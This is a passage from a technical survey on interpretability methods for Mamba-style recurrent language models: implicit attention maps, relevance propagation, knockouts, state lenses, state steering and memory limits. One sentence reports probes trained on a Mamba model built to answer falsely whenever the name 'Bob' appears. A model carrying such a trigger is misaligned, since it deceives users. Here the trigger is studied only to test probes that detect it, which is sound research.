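To test the maps, Ali and colleagues blacked out between 10 and 90 percent of an image's pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first. The transformer's map did better on both tests. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first gave an area of 16.6 percent for Mamba-Attribution and 15.4 percent for the transformer version, while removing the lowest-ranked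 first gave 39.6 and 48.1 percent.

Comparisons across models are hard to interpret because Mamba may simply tolerate black patches less well. Ali and colleagues suggest this and propose blurring patches instead. They aimed to show that Mamba's matrices are about as useful for explanation as a transformer's. They also compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with BERT-large on film reviews, and the two attribution methods again performed comparably.

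### Adding the gate and the convolution

The matrix α covers only the recurrence. The short convolution and activation function before it and the gate after it also affect how much a token contributes. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, therefore compute a matrix for almost the whole block:

H = W α Z F.

F is the convolution written as a matrix, and Z and W are diagonal matrices for the activation and the gate. The activation, SiLU, multiplies its input x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. Zimerman and colleagues put these sigmoid factors into Z, so H times the input gives the block's output exactly, apart from biases and linear layers that treat each token separately. They add one more diagonal matrix for Mamba-2's normalisation, and derive similar matrices for Griffin and RWKV, two other recurrent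 architectures.

In the running example, suppose each token's value is the average of its own input and the previous token's, with the keys and decays unchanged and Z equal to the identity. The weights 0.25, 0 and 0.6 on the convolved values become 0.125, 0.3 and 0.3 on the original inputs. The second token had no weight in α, but it now has the same weight as the third because its input contributes to the third token's value. A gate of 0.1 would divide all three weights by 10, and a negative gate would reverse their signs.

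Including these parts improved every score in the image tests. The first two comparisons of Mamba and transformers below measure accuracy as pixels are removed, and the last measures how well the map overlaps with the object's true outline. All numbers are percentages.

| Test | Map | Recurrence only (Ali and colleagues) | Whole block (Zimerman and colleagues) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
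| Highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better) | Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| | Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| | Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) | Raw attention | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| | Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| | Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Overlap with object (higher is better) | Raw attention | 45.1 | 47.3 | 36.9 |
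| | Rollout | 51.5 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| | Attribution | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

The two Mamba columns are for the same kind of model, so the difference between them is easier to interpret than their difference from the transformer. In an ablation, the overlap score fell from 62.5 to 55.8 without the gate and to 50.6 without the convolution. The recurrence alone scored 53.2, so including the gate but not the convolution was worse than including neither. Removing the activation lowered the score only to 62.4.

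The maps also helped with prompting. AMPLIFY uses attribution scores to improve prompts with worked examples. On a sarcasm test, it raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba from 44.5 percent to 53.1 percent with the older matrices and to 56.2 percent with the new ones.

### Contributions instead of weights

A large weight on a short value vector adds little to the output. In the running example, the third token has 2.4 times the weight of the first and its value is twice as long, so it contributes 4.8 times as much. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) computes the vector that each token contributes to a block's output and uses its length as the score. It combines the channels before taking the length, so channels with opposite signs don't cancel as they do in an average of matrices.

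The SiLU activation after the convolution makes it unclear how much of the output to attribute to each token. Suppose two neighbouring tokens contribute 2 and −1 to the convolution. Their sum is 1, which SiLU turns into 0.73. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each contribution separately and get 1.76 and −0.27, which add up to 1.49, about twice the actual output. Zimerman and colleagues multiply both contributions by sigmoid(1) = 0.73 and get 1.46 and −0.73, which add up correctly, but each token's share now depends on the other token.

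Pitorro and Treviso also retrained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 without the SiLU activation, which made their decomposition exact. Its translation quality was 83.3 on a standard scale, compared with 83.6 for a model that had the same extra training but kept SiLU. Both models' maps had an error of 0.46 in aligning words between the two languages. The approximation apparently did little harm in this test.

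They also used a task where the right links seem obvious. Small models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend on its source or a direct neighbour. The scores' average precision in identifying these links was 0.49 for the recurrence-only matrix and 0.86 for LaTIM on Mamba-2, and 0.36 and 0.41 on Mamba-1. The expected links describe how a model could copy, but a trained model might route the information differently within a layer.

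### Propagating relevance backwards

Another approach, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the model's final score among the inputs layer by layer, and the total must stay the same at every layer. A simple way to start is to multiply each input by its gradient, but this changes the total wherever two quantities that depend on the input are multiplied together. For y = x² at x = 3, the output is 9, but the gradient times the input is 6 · 3 = 18.

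Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found three such places in Mamba-1 and changed how gradients pass through each:

- For the activation, they hold the sigmoid factor fixed.
- In the recurrence, they hold A_t, B_t and C_t fixed.
- At the gate, they hold half of the product fixed, so that relevance no longer doubles.

Holding the recurrence's parameters fixed makes relevance propagate through exactly the implicit attention matrix. In the running example, the output is (1.45, 0). If the score is its first coordinate, the three tokens get relevances of 0.25, 0 and 1.2, which add up to 1.45. Without this rule, if keys, values and queries are all proportional to the token vectors and the decays are constant, the gradients times the inputs add up to 4.35, three times the score. Unlike a raw attention map, relevance also reflects how later layers use the output.

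Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the scores by removing inputs from highest score to lowest and from lowest to highest, then measuring the gap between the areas under the two curves of the model's output. On film reviews with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, the gap was 1.98 for MambaLRP and 1.19 for Mamba-Attribution. On images, the gaps were 4.72 and 2.68. Without the rule for the recurrence, MambaLRP's gap fell to 0.58 on film reviews and 0.14 on images, so that rule matters most.

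In Pitorro and Treviso's copying test with Mamba-1, MambaLRP had an average precision of 0.22, lower than the plain implicit matrix's 0.36. MambaLRP did better than the implicit matrix in translation. Measured against human-made word alignments with the smaller Mamba-1 model, its error rate was 0.50, compared with 0.84 for the implicit matrix and 0.46 for LaTIM. However, MambaLRP combined all layers, while the other two figures come from the best single layer.

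The newest method, *MambaLIFT* (2026), divides up the difference between the model's score for an image and its score for a reference image, such as a uniform one in the average colour. The paper compares the method on the image model VMamba with MambaLRP and with Integrated Gradients, which also uses a reference. The choice of reference could favour a method if the test replaces removed pixels with the same kind of image. *MambaLIFT* treats the choice of reference and the choice of replacement separately, and uses one set of images to select settings and another for the final comparison.

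*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points to another problem with such tests. Methods differ in how many tokens they give sizeable scores, and this can affect the result.

A map can also look plausible without describing the model correctly. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps with records of where people looked. On natural images, the maps covered almost the same regions as human gaze, but their intensities had almost no linear correlation with it. Agreement was stronger on medical images. Neither result shows whether the maps are faithful to the model, because a model may use parts of an image that people ignore. In one of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' examples, the relevance map exposed a watermark that influenced the classification, and a test of overlap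 with the object would lower the map's score for highlighting it.

### Cutting one link

Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a connection. In a transformer, attention knockout blocks the link from token s to token t and measures how the prediction changes. The same intervention has an exact counterpart in the recurrent state. The write of token s survives in S_t as v_s k_sᵀ A_{s+1} ⋯ A_t, so setting its weight to zero is the same as reading from a state without it:

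o_t = (S_t − v_s k_sᵀ A_{s+1} ⋯ A_t) q_t.

In the running example with decay 0.5, the first token's write has shrunk to [[0.25, 0], [0, 0]] by step 3. Subtracting it from S_3 = [[1.45, 1.6], [0, 0.5]] leaves [[1.2, 1.6], [0, 0.5]]. For the query (1, 0), this changes the output from (1.45, 0) to (1.2, 0), the same result as setting the weight of 0.25 to zero.

The edit applies only to this read. If the layer carries the edited state forward, the first token also loses its links to all later outputs. Skipping the write at step 1 removes every link from that token, including the one to its own output. None of these edits requires the T × T matrix, because the layer only has to track v_s and the row vector that multiplies it. Here, that row vector goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0).

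Knockout works differently in softmax attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) describes the usual method, which sets a score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow to keep their sum at 1. In the original softmax example, cutting the first token raises the other two weights from 0.18 and 0.33 to 0.35 and 0.65. An unnormalised linear layer leaves the other weights unchanged, so the same knockout can have different effects in the two architectures even if the models learned the same things.

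Cutting a token's link also differs from deleting the token, because a token with zero weight can still affect the output by adding a step of decay to earlier tokens. In the decayed example, the second token has zero weight for the query (1, 0), so cutting its link doesn't change the output. But if the second token were deleted, the first would decay once instead of twice, and the output would be (1.7, 0) instead of (1.45, 0).

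Under the delta rule, a token also erases older content, so cutting its link removes what it wrote but does not restore what it erased. With β = 1 and no decay, the output for the query (1, 0) is (1.84, −0.48), and the three values have weights of 0.64, −0.48 and 0.6. Cutting the third token's link removes 0.6 · (2, 0) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). If the third token had never appeared, the memory would still be the identity matrix and the output would be (1, 0).

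One could instead remove the corrected value from the parallel training form. For the third token, this value is (1.4, −0.8), and subtracting 0.6 times it does give (1, 0). But the same method gives (0.84, −0.48) for the first token, whereas deleting that token gives (1.2, −0.48). The results differ because the third token's correction still subtracts content that is no longer there. Finding the effect of deleting a token from a delta-rule layer generally requires rerunning the recurrence without it.

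### Knockouts in trained models

Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried to cut individual links between tokens in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 by subtracting one token's term from the recurrence's output. The model could often still use the token when copying text or recalling facts. The convolution covers four tokens, so information about a token also enters the values of the next three, and the activation makes that information hard to remove accurately. They therefore replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average vector, which stops information from that token reaching any later token in that layer.

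They applied this to 700 facts, in windows of ten layers. Blocking the tokens that state the relation (such as "professionally played") in early-middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to half. Blocking the subject had strong effects in the early layers and in layers 43 to 48. Since the method also changes all the tokens in between, it cannot show which information goes directly to the last token.

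In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut individual links between tokens in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 by setting entries of the implicit attention matrices to zero. They used 672 facts that all their models completed correctly and cut links in nine consecutive layers at a time. In every model, including GPT-2, cutting the links from the subject to the last token in late-intermediate layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer. GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token, but the Mamba models did not.

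This partly answers the objection about the convolution. Some single cuts had large effects despite the leak, so those links evidently carry something the models need. But when a cut has no effect, the information may still have reached the output through the next three tokens. With the activation factors held fixed, setting an entry of Zimerman and colleagues' H to zero would block that route for values, but nearby keys and decays would still depend on the token.

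Endy and colleagues also divided Mamba's channels by decay rate. Cutting the subject's links in only the slowest-decaying third had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. This fits the algebra, since a write that fades within a few tokens cannot carry information about the subject to the end of the sentence.

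When they cut the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. This is hard to explain as lost information, and they offer no explanation. They caution that a knockout puts the model in a state it would not normally reach, so some changes in probability may come from the disruption itself. They argue that effects confined to particular tokens and layers are more likely to reflect specific missing information. Even then, a knockout shows only that a connection matters, and identifying what passes through it requires decoding the state.

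## Reading and editing the recurrent state

In a recurrent layer, later tokens can get information from earlier ones only through S_t, except for what the short convolution passes on from the last few tokens. Different sets of key-value pairs can produce the same matrix, so no method can recover the original writes from S_t alone. Researchers can still measure what the matrix returns for a query, how it affects later predictions, and what changes when they edit it.

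### Which entries have a fixed meaning

With scalar decay, the update is S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ. Multiplying it from the right by any invertible matrix G gives

S_t G = a_t S_{t-1} G + v_t (Gᵀk_t)ᵀ.

Multiplying the state S_t on the right by an invertible matrix G gives the same recurrence with keys Gᵀk_t. If the queries become G⁻¹q_t, the outputs don't change, because (S_t G)(G⁻¹q_t) = S_t q_t. When keys and queries are plain linear projections of the token, the trained projection matrices can absorb G. Infinitely many models therefore have identical outputs but different states, so a single entry of S_t has no meaning on its own.

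In the three-token example with a decay of 0.5, the final state is [[1.45, 1.6], [0, 0.5]]. Rotating the key basis with G = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]] changes the state to [[2.15, −0.2], [0.4, 0.3]] and the query from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8). The output is (1.45, 0) in both cases, even though the top right entry of the state changes from 1.6, the largest in the matrix, to −0.2. A change of key basis preserves the rank of the state for any invertible G, but it preserves the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, only when G is a rotation or reflection.

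Most trained layers allow less freedom than this. If every key entry has its own decay rate, as in Mamba-1, the transition stays diagonal only when G reorders or rescales the entries. The delta rule uses the same key to erase and to write, so with keys of length 1, G must be a rotation or a reflection. Adding per-entry decay to the delta rule removes that freedom too. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) lists a variant of Gated DeltaNet that combines the two, with the transition (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t).

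Mamba-2 has scalar decay, but *GHOST* (2026) gives equations in which the projected keys and queries, B and C, pass through a convolution and then the SiLU activation, entry by entry. A matrix G applied after SiLU can be folded back into the projection only if it is a reordering.

The state's entries can be unreadable even when it has a preferred basis. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines Mamba models trained on associative recall, where the input lists key-value pairs and then asks for some of the values. The raw state has no visible pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary gives a table with a row and a column for every token, and this table closely matches the true list of pairs. The models learned to compress the table into the state and decompress it when reading. The convolution helps by shifting each key one position later, so that the key and its value enter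 the state in the same write.

Some models give each entry of the state a fixed meaning by design. In the HiPPO framework, the state holds the coefficients of a polynomial fitted to a signal's past. If the fit weights all points in a recent window equally, for example, the first coefficient is the signal's average over that window and the second is its linear trend. Most SSMs that use HiPPO use it only to initialize the state dynamics, which training can then change. *HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) keeps the polynomial meaning while adding features of newer models. One variant multiplies the speed of the whole update by a learned number, which is equivalent to stretching time around informative inputs. The experiments use synthetic tasks, so they do not show that a language model could work this way.

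### A controllability score

Control theory studies how far an input can steer a system's state and how much of the state appears in its outputs. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) applies these ideas to Mamba with an Influence Score, which adds up the sizes of a token's effects on the current output and all later ones. By this definition, the score for one channel is the sum of the absolute values in the token's column of the implicit attention matrix, which does not depend on the basis used for the state.

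Their algorithm instead takes the absolute value of every entry of A, B and C first, then sums over state entries at the end. With B = (1, 1), C = (1, −1) and no decay, the token's true effect is 1 − 1 = 0, but the algorithm gives 2. In a basis rotated by 45 degrees, the same B and C become (√2, 0) and (0, −√2), and the algorithm gives 0. Mamba-1's separate decay rates rule out such a rotation, so the score is well defined for Mamba-1, but it still counts effects that cancel.

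Mabrok and Zafari report that the score grows with model size and training data. On reasoning prompts it averaged 127 for a 130-million-parameter Mamba, 214 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one and 292 for a model of the same size trained on a cleaner dataset. In all three, late layers scored 6 to 11 times as high as early ones. Comparisons between models or layers are hard to interpret, because doubling C and the skip term D in a Mamba-1 layer and halving its output projection doubles the layer's score without changing the model's outputs. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between tokens within a layer, where content words scored 15 to 20 percent higher than function words in the model trained on cleaner data.

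The score needs no fitting because it follows directly from the model's recurrence. However, only the definition uses the unrolled form exactly, and the algorithm gives at best an upper bound.

### Averaging derivatives into a readout

Wang and Reid asked which concepts a Mamba model holds in its state while it works towards an answer. They adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2026. The original lens reads the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its output to. The lens uses an average Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, to estimate how a change at some point inside the model would affect its final vectors, from which the model predicts words.

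Wang and Reid use the state lens to turn a layer's state into a ranking of words, without training on labelled concepts. They flatten the state into one long vector s_t and let Z be the sum of the last layer's residual vectors over the positions of a text. The matrix J is the derivative of Z with respect to s_t, averaged over positions and over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts of up to 128 tokens. To read a state, they compute J s_t, apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and look at which words rank highest.

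The derivative itself comes from an exact recurrence. The state at step t can affect the rest of the model through the layer's output at t or through its state at t + 1. If r_t is the derivative through the output alone and g_t is the full derivative, then

g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}.

Holding the transitions fixed in this calculation introduces no approximation, because they depend on the layer's input, which the layer's own state cannot affect. With a decay of 0.5 and three tokens, g_3 = r_3, g_2 = r_2 + 0.5 r_3 and g_1 = r_1 + 0.5 r_2 + 0.25 r_3. Their sum is r_1 + 1.5 r_2 + 1.75 r_3, so a running total of decay products gives the average without storing a Jacobian for every token. The same recurrence works for Mamba-1, which has a decay for every state entry, and Mamba-2, which has one decay per head. The averaging, however, produces a new J for each model and is not guaranteed to work.

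A fixed change of basis does not affect this readout. If the state becomes T s_t, the derivative becomes J T⁻¹, and the product is still J s_t. This no longer holds when the change of basis varies with the text. For example, Mamba-3 can be written in two equivalent ways, with its rotations acting either on the state or on the keys and queries. The change of basis between these forms varies with the text, so averaging the derivatives gives a different lens for each. Wang and Reid use coordinates that rotate with the current token.

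### Recovering intermediate concepts

The tests use six families of prompts with a known intermediate concept that is not the answer: multi-step questions, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, word association and typo correction. Wang and Reid take each concept's best rank across all layers. A score of 1 means the concept always ranks first in at least one layer, and 0 means it never reaches the top 100. The results for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 are below. The second column gives the best of three residual-stream methods: the Jacobian lens, the logit lens (which applies the output matrix directly) and the tuned lens (which trains a map for each layer).

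| Task | Residual, Jacobian lens | Residual, best method | State | Scrambled state | State and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
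| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

The state readout scored higher than the best residual method on all six tasks. On arithmetic, the Jacobian lens scored 0.795 on the state and 0.460 on the residual, but the tuned lens narrowed the gap by scoring 0.666. A state has far more entries than a residual vector, which might help any readout. To control for this, the state's entries were shuffled in a fixed way before reading, which kept their number the same but broke their match with the lens. Scores fell close to zero on most tasks. On poetry, the shuffled state still scored half as much as the real one, so the evidence there is weak.

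The other models gave less uniform results. The state readout beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of six families for Mamba-1 and standard Mamba-3, and on four for Mamba-3's multi-input version. These counts use the better of two state lenses for each family, which somewhat favours the state. The sum of the state and residual readouts beat the residual lens on all six families for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and on five for both versions of Mamba-3, so the state and the residual stream evidently hold partly different information.

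### How long content stays readable

One prompt asks which country the US state with the Space Needle shares its northern border with. The answer is Canada, and the prompt never names Seattle. In layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranks "Seattle" first at every token from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model reads "its northern border", then returns to first place at the end.

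The reverse also happens. When Mamba-2 is asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" becomes readable in the residual stream near the end but never enters the state lens's top 100, and the model still answers correctly.

Wang and Reid chose those prompts as illustrations, so they also tested the models more systematically on lists of 80 words. They counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3. The residual lens recovered 2.1 in Pythia, a transformer similar in size to the Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models.

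These numbers do not measure memory capacity. Testing only some of Mamba-1's layers gave a count of 0.3 instead of 7.5. Decomposing the same readouts another way gave about 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2. The models also never had to recite the list, so they may not be able to recall the words that were readable.

### Steering the state

A concept that can be read from the state might play no part in the computation, so Wang and Reid tested this by editing the states. For each word, the lens gives a direction in the state that should make the model more likely to output that word. Let a be the unit vector in this direction for the word the model would output without the edit, such as "Canada", and b the unit vector for the target word, such as "Brazil".

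The baseline edit swaps the state's coordinates along a and b. This can push the state towards a if it already leans towards b. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the swap turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), as intended, but it turns (−3, 1) into (1, −3), which favours a. Sign-guarded steering, the proposed alternative, adds |xᵀa|(b − a) to the state x. The same two states become (0, 4) and (−6, 4), so both move towards b.

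They applied the edits at every prompt position in the middle half of the layers. In the first test, the model had to name a member of a category, and an edit succeeded if the target entered the top five predictions. The second test used 90 two-hop questions. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about Einstein's first name, the model should answer "Isaac". The table gives the results for sign-guarded steering, including those for NVIDIA's hybrid, Nemotron 3.5.

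| Model | Names target, state edit | Names target, state and residual edit | Two-hop answer, state edit | Two-hop answer, state and residual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 489 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

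Editing only the state made the models name the target in most trials. Exchanging coordinates in the state succeeded in only 31, 1, 7 and 0 trials. The direction of the edit matters, because random edits of the same size never worked in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 and rarely worked in the others, and reversing the guarded edit in Mamba-2 never worked. But guarded edits accumulate as the text goes on and can become larger than exchanges, so part of their advantage may come from size. Fixing every edit at a small size in Mamba-2 reduced the successes from 258 to 49.

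On two-hop questions, the edits usually made the model output the wrong answer. With both state and residual edits, Mamba-3 output the inserted concept itself on 74 of 90 questions, for example "Newton" instead of "Isaac". Adding the residual edit also made some successful state edits fail. In a question about an elephant's nose, Wang and Reid changed the elephant to a snake. Editing only the state gave the requested answer, "tongue", while editing both gave "snake".

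Before any edit, the small models Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 answered only 20, 25 and 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so a failed edit does not always mean that the state is irrelevant. But another test also suggests that the answers don't depend on the edited parts of the state. Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's state, throughout the middle half of its layers, and all 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. Either the model does not need those directions for its answers or it has the same information elsewhere.

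The choice of coordinates matters more for editing than for reading. If one key entry in a Mamba-1 layer becomes ten times larger and the matching query entry ten times smaller, the outputs stay the same. The derivative with respect to the affected state entries becomes ten times smaller, but an equivalent change to those entries must be ten times larger. A step along the derivative therefore makes different edits in two models that compute the same function. Rotations alone do not cause this problem.

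### Earlier tools on recurrent models

The first attempt to steer a Mamba state avoided this dependence, though not by design. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, averaged the states of Mamba and RWKV-5 models separately over examples with and without a certain behaviour, then added the difference between the two averages to the state. Any fixed change of basis transforms this difference in the same way as the state, so the edit has the same effect in any basis.

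Steering had modest effects. Editing the residual stream of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba changed the probability of any of the seven tested behaviours by at most 0.15. Editing the state as well increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a residual edit already changes the state. They also added the difference between the state vectors for "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV-5's state once, before it began a story, and this was enough to produce a French story. A single edit can last because a matrix M added to the state at step t contributes M A_{t+1} ⋯ A_u q_u to the output at a later step u, just as a stored key-value pair does, and fades at the same rate.

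Paulo and colleagues refitted existing methods instead of using that formula, and most of their other tests concerned the residual stream, which transformers also have. Tuned lenses predicted the next word better than the logit lens in every layer. The researchers also trained probes (simple classifiers) on a Mamba model that gave false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes trained only on truthful contexts could still pick out the correct answers, about as well as in a comparable transformer.

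In 2024, Sen Sharma and colleagues edited facts in Mamba by changing its slow weights rather than its recurrent state. They used ROME, a method that treats a trained matrix W as an associative memory. To make the model output that Emmanuel Macron is president of England, ROME takes the vector k that enters W at the end of "Emmanuel Macron", finds a value v that would produce the false answer, and adds a rank-one matrix to W so that the edited matrix returns approximately v for k. In transformers, ROME usually edits a matrix in a feed-forward layer, but Mamba has no feed-forward layers. In tests on 2,000 facts, ROME could edit each of Mamba's three large projection matrices in early to middle layers, and editing the output projection worked best.

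The delta rule performs nearly the same operation on fast weights. One delta-rule write with β = 1 makes the plain additive state [[2.2, 1.6], [0, 1]] return (1, 0) for the key (1, 0) by changing its top left entry from 2.2 to 1. Key 3 then returns (1.88, 0.8) instead of (2.6, 0.8). ROME is designed to limit this kind of side effect on unrelated facts. The edited state applies only to the current text, whereas an edit to W applies to every text. Despite the resemblance, Sen Sharma and colleagues had to search all layers and matrices for a good place to edit. A rank-one edit works on any linear map, so its success is not evidence for or against Mamba being a form of attention.

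They also copied single activations from a run with one subject, such as Michael Jordan, into a run with another, such as Pelé. Copying the recurrence's output brought back the first subject's answer mainly at the last token in late layers, much as copying attention outputs does in GPT models. But unlike feed-forward layers in transformers, no part of Mamba had strong effects only at the subject.

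### Amplifying bottlenecks

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steer SSMs to improve their general performance. They first look for a layer that seems to squeeze information through few parameters (layer 20 in a 130-million-parameter Mamba). In that layer, they select the activations that vary most between texts, test the effect of removing them, and multiply them by 5 or 2. They tuned these settings once for each model, on general text rather than the benchmarks, and scores rose by an average of 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks.

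The method starts from the exact unrolled form, using Ali and colleagues' implicit attention matrices. It then averages the matrices over heads, reduces them to one weight per token, and rescales these weights to run from 0 to 1, so the exact form no longer guarantees anything about the resulting vectors. The multipliers come from a search on general text. The selection kept 668 of 768 candidates, so the edit amplifies most of the layer, and the improvement is weak evidence for a narrow bottleneck. As a further check, Mohan and colleagues trained a modified Mamba from scratch. It did better on long texts, but it combined seven changes.

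### Passing a state to another model

Two layers that differ only by a fixed basis change can exchange states through one matrix. Separately trained models have no such matrix, so Cai and colleagues learned a conversion between Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. A small model processes a text, the method converts everything it has stored, and a larger model continues without processing the text itself. For a 16,000-token input, converting from the 4B model to the 27B model took 0.40 seconds, compared with 8.64 seconds for the 27B model to process the input. The 0.40 seconds excludes the 4B model's processing time.

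Each recurrent layer of the 27B model receives a mixture of states from four layers of the smaller one. The main map combines heads and layers but never mixes positions within the 128 × 128 matrices. This assumes that a given row and column mean roughly the same thing in both models, which the algebra does not guarantee. Training corrects some of the mismatch by adjusting the map until the larger model's predictions are close to those it would make after reading the text itself.

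Copying the target state more accurately did not always help. In one diagnostic with the 4B and 27B models, the converted states had a relative squared error of 1.01, so the error was about as large as the states. A correction lowered the error to 0.28, but the predictions' divergence from the correct ones rose from 0.648 to 0.691. This can happen because an error E affects an output only through E q_t, where q_t is the query. If all queries point along (1, 0), the error [[0, 1], [0, 0]] has no effect on the outputs, while the smaller error [[0.3, 0], [0, 0]] changes every output.

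The recurrent states mattered most in the transfer. Cai and colleagues replaced parts of the converted memory with what the 27B model would have stored itself. Replacing the recurrent states reduced the divergence from 0.593 to 0.101, replacing the attention caches reduced it to 0.335, and replacing both reduced it to 0.017. Replacing only the convolution buffers made no improvement. In another test, they erased a 9B model's convolution buffers and restored parts of its memory four tokens later, when the errors had already spread into the recurrent states. At the eighth token, the divergence was 0.007 after restoring the states and 0.070 after restoring the buffers.

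On five benchmarks, the 27B model kept 89.9 percent of its normal scores when it took over from the 4B model and 94.1 percent when it took over from the 9B model. Its average accuracy after taking over from the 4B model was 73.0 percent, compared with 81.3 percent when it read the text itself and 71.4 percent for the 4B model alone. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 88.3 percent after the same handoff, slightly below the 4B model's 89.4 percent. The larger model can continue sensibly from the converted state, but it loses most of its advantage over the smaller model.

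## Comparing memory limits across architectures

Linear attention, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet layers with the same dimensions all carry a d_v × d_k matrix from one token to the next. Any limit that depends only on the size of this matrix applies to all three, but limits that depend on how a layer writes to the matrix or reads from it can differ.

### Counting bits

A 128 × 128 state has 16,384 entries, which take up 262,144 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the state can record at most about 16,800 tokens, however the layer encodes them.

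The bit count allows about 131 times as many pairs as the 128 allowed by orthogonal keys, because the two limits assume different kinds of value. Under the orthogonal-key limit, a value can be any vector of 128 numbers, which takes 128 × 16 = 2,048 bits at the same precision. If the keys are known in advance, 128 such values fill the 262,144 bits exactly, so the two limits agree for arbitrary vectors. The higher limit assumes that each value is a token from a known vocabulary, which takes about 1/131 as many bits as an arbitrary vector.

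The orthogonal-key limit applies only if the layer reads its memory by multiplying S by a query, but it holds even if the entries of S are exact real numbers. The bit-count limit applies to any method of reading and writing, including nonlinear ones, but it requires the entries to have finite precision and the choices to be independent and equally likely, since predictable text takes fewer bits per token.

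Linear memories store far less than the bit count allows when they have to pick items from a list. The earlier limits on n log n/d², 1/8 for the plain sum of outer products and 1/2 for the best matrix, equal about 0.18 and 0.72 bits per entry, out of the 16 available. Trained models also seem to work with fewer than 16 bits. Yao and colleagues stored the states of Qwen3.8-27B at an average of 4.6 bits per entry with almost no loss on reasoning benchmarks. At that precision, the bit-count ceiling for one head drops to about 4,800 tokens.

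### Lower bounds for copying and recall

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on copying for every model that summarises its input in a finite state and generates its output from that state. After reading the prompt, a model with |S| possible states can produce at most |S| different outputs. If it must copy a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D, it therefore succeeds on at most a fraction |S|/D^L of strings. If its state holds fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits, it fails more than half the time, and past the limit each further token cuts the best possible success rate by a factor of D. The bound holds however many parameters the model has and however slow its updates are.

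The same paper constructs a two-layer transformer that copies random strings using a width that grows only logarithmically with their length. Its cache still grows in proportion to the length, so it uses about as much memory as the lower bound requires.

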